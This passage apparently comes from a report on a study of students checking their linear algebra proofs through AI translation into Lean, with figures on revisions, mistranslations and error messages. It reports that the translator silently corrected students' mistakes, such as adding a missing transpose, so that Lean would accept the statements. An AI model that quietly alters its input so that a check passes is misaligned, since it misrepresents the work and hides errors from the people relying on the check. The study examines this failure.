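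The researchers studied 23 students from an advanced linear algebra course. Students made progress in 52 of the 87 revisions they wrote after receiving feedback, and got stuck or went in the wrong direction in about 25 others. The study had no control group, so it does not show whether students would have done better with a textbook, a tutor or a language model. The students were also checking their own proofs, which is different from checking a model's explanation.

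The study is still useful for understanding how people check translations. Guo and colleagues found that the system mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A common cause was the translator correcting a small mistake so that Lean would accept the statement. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), the translator would add the transpose. Gui and colleagues found similar silent repairs in other translators.

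Showing the translation gave students a chance to notice these repairs. In 11 revisions, they found their own mistake because the translated statement differed from what they had written. Students agreed with the researchers' expert judges on 83% of the mistranslations and 87% of the accurate translations.

In three cases, students did not notice a mistranslation, usually because the step was green, meaning it had passed. They tended to look first at steps with error messages and pay less attention to green ones. All three oversights led to revisions that did not help. The researchers later required students to confirm every translation before submitting their work, but most did so only after fixing the steps with error messages.

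The expert judges thought only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the mistake in an understandable way. Lean often failed on a small technical detail that the student would not normally write down, and the message described that detail instead of the larger problem.

The Lean code was of little use as an explanation. After a short introduction to the language, 20 of the 23 students said reading the code gave them no extra information they needed, though they found it useful to know that the code existed. The other three learned something from the plain-language comments in the code. Students became more confident in their proofs mainly by checking that each translated step matched what they meant.

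Someone reading a model's explanation would find this check harder. The students could compare each translation with what they had meant to say, but the reader has only the model's words. If those words are ambiguous, a translation may look accurate even though it changes the argument's meaning.
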